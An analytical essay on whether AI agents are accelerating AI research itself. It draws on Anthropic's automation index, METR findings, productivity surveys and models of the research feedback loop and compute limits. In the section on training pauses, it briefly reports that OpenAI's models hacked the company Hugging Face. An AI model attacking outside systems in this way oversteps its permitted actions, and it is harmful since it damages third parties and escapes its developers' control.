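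In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. As Tadepalli (2026) describes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic sorted its model-development work into 378 types of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far Claude had automated it. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human). At level 3, AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

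OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic both measured themselves, and Anthropic published only overall shares, so outsiders cannot check which tasks it counted. These measures are also a poor guide to speed, because an agent can lead a task from start to finish and still spend most of the time waiting for chips.

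An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, was less encouraging. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the outcome fits Anthropic's view that Claude is much better at running experiments than at deciding which ones matter.

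### From faster staff to faster progress

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its new model, Mythos Preview, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times. Anthropic expected the real figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had little confidence in a similar survey from Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and pointed to its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In METR's own survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

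Even accurate figures for staff would not show how much faster a whole project goes. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it instant would at most double the project's speed, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into this limit because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. There is a similar gap outside AI companies. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching rise in downloads.

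Estimates differ widely on how much AI progress speeds up when labour becomes more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's view that doubling the overall rate of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large as the one Anthropic observed. The article argues that a much smaller uplift would be enough. The last column of the table shows what each estimate implies for a fourfold gain in labour productivity, assuming every doubling has the same effect.

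| Source of estimate | Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress with labour four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times | 1.8 times the old pace |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands its model | About 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads its estimate | About 40 times | 1.3 times |

### Whether progress has sped up

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster in April 2024, when the rate increased by 90 per cent. Agents are an unlikely cause, because Claude was writing almost none of Anthropic's code at that time. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Since September 2024 the best score has risen steadily by about 14 points a year, and the spread of agents in 2026 has not visibly changed that rate.

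Another measure is the length of task a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. In Anthropic's examples from its own models, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. The length rose more than twentyfold in the first year and eightfold in the second, although agents did far more of the research work in the second. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they give no sign that agents sped up progress.

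The best evidence for a speed-up comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, tested unreleased models and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October, mainly by helping human researchers, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation.

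METR's finding may be consistent with the straight line on the index, because the line shows whichever company is in front, while METR tracked Anthropic. Anthropic trailed OpenAI for most of the year before June 2026 and then overtook it. A company that is catching up improves faster than the frontier for a while, even if the frontier's pace hasn't changed. Agents are also most likely to help with well-specified tasks.

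The index could also miss a recent speed-up. One model's score can be uncertain by about half a year's progress at the usual rate, as with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, whose range is 151.5 to 158.4. A method that agents develop in August may also not reach a released model until the following year. And because ideas get harder to find, progress might have slowed without the agents, so a steady trend could hide their contribution.

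Training pauses have probably mattered less so far. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the start-up Hugging Face. The pauses came in August and September, too late to delay most of the models that the index covers. Even a month without progress would leave the index only about one point lower.

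### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues model the feedback loop between AI and AI research. People and AI systems find better algorithms, which make the next AI system more capable for the same training compute, and that system then helps find further improvements. The question is whether the loop can keep speeding up progress without more people or chips. This is a demanding condition, because if agents doubled research effort once and then stopped improving, progress would speed up at first and then slow again as the easier ideas ran out.

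The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

- the return to research, which is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort
- the extra research effort that one more point on the Epoch index brings
- the number of index points gained from better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They set the number of points at 6.5, based on how the index rises with training compute. With that value, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points. Tripling it again requires about three times the research effort. The loop therefore continues only if seven more points of ability triple the laboratory's effort. By their estimate, each point must raise effort by about 15 per cent.

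They then compare this threshold with progress since February 2025. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies disagreed about whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI had since made staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's poll suggests, each point would have raised productivity by about 9 per cent. At that rate, seven points would less than double research effort, but the loop requires it to triple. Meeting the threshold over all 16 points would have required staff to become about twelve times as productive.

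The 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Staff overestimate their gains, and research also depends on chips, whose supply agents do not increase. If researchers' pay makes up a third of the cost of research, output per researcher could rise fourfold while total research effort rose by only about 60 per cent, or 3 per cent per point.

But an average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the returns are probably increasing. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three, when improvements at every stage of development are counted. With that figure and their other values, the threshold falls to between 7 and 8 per cent, which even the existing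 9 per cent would exceed. Their calculation is useful mainly because it shows what a company would have to measure.

Agents may also speed up only part of the work. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of progress that end when AI helps little with the remaining problems.

### The tasks left to people

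Tadepalli objects to models that measure research effort with a single number, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

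However many agents a company has, the tasks that only people can do limit its research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research capacity by at most

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between research tasks. The table gives this maximum for σ = 0, where no task can make up for another, and for Tadepalli's main value of 0.61.

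| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum if σ = 0 | Maximum if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |

The first row uses the share of work that Claude led at Anthropic in August. The comparison is loose because Claude still needs supervision on the work it leads and helps with most of the rest. Even so, it suggests why 30,000 agents might not have transformed the company's research.

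Efficiency matters because chips are limited. If AI takes over more tasks without using less computing power per task, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. Tadepalli estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, and it must exceed one for acceleration to sustain itself. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45, well above that threshold. When he drew the inputs at random from the range of published estimates, both ratios exceeded one in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of such an acceleration.

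The estimate for capability may be too high. Tadepalli had no data on which tasks AI can do, so he inferred the share it can do from the length of task models can complete. He assumed each doubling of this length automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people, and that a doubling takes 131 days. By that rule, the share left to people should have fallen by about 70 per cent between February and August 2026. On Anthropic's index, the share of work that Claude did not lead fell by only about a quarter. Staff can be slow to hand over tasks that a model could do, but the difference is large.

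Tadepalli also leaves out experimental compute, which he considers one of the biggest potential constraints. His finding that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 per cent of cases therefore applies only to the two limits he modelled.

### What 900 times the labour might achieve

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, is about experimental compute. Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024, before agents were much use. Each interviewee imagined that their company had 30 digital copies of every employee, all thinking 30 times as fast, or 900 times the labour. The copies would run on additional chips, and the compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

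| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Shorter-term progress | Longer-term progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 3 years' worth in 2 | 10 years' worth in 4 or 5 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 1.5 | No figure |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | No figure | 60 years' worth in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in about 4 months | 10 years' worth in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No figure | 3 years' worth in 1 | 10 years' worth in 1 or 2 |

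Most of the researchers thought experiments would be the main limit, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Forethought summarises the answers as an overall speed-up of 2 to 20 times. If every doubling of labour had the same effect, four times the labour would make progress between 1.15 and 1.8 times as fast. The first few doublings probably have more effect than later ones, because the queue for chips gets longer as labour grows. All this rests on the answers of five people from the interviewers' own networks, who probably expected faster progress than most of the field.

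The interviews also left out a constraint that companies now face, which is that agents need chips that could otherwise run experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that its managers find agents valuable. But such growth cannot continue for long, because a share that is already above 1 per cent cannot grow a hundredfold again.

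### Better experiments instead of more chips

Agents could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments. The five researchers disagreed about how much this would help. Two expected better design to speed up experiments by only 10 to 15 per cent, while two others expected it to at least double their speed. One thought that competent researchers already choose nearly as well as anyone could. Another thought that a few experiments matter far more than the rest, so better judgement would help a lot. It is also uncertain how much research taste varies among people.

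AI agents can most easily increase the number of small experiments, because writing the code takes up much of the time and agents write code quickly. But some methods work only in large models. One interviewee gave the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The comparison favours Claude, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice could have been better.

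In another test, Anthropic's agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent using about $18,000 of compute, which is little money for such a result. They worked a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times as many as the two people would have worked. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

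Anthropic also argues that taste may matter less than people think, because most progress consists of scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. That describes much of a laboratory's daily work, but it fits less well with the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that two changes, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, account for most of the measured gain in algorithms between 2012 and 2023.

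### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Even well-chosen experiments take time. Trammell points out that some calculations in training cannot start until earlier ones finish. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. If a new method needs five successive three-week rounds of testing, it will take at least 15 weeks, however many agents work on it.

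Agents have an advantage over people in a large group. New copies start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs, so the parallelisation penalty may be smaller for them. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once, though his ceiling would still apply. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, to find the point at which additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.
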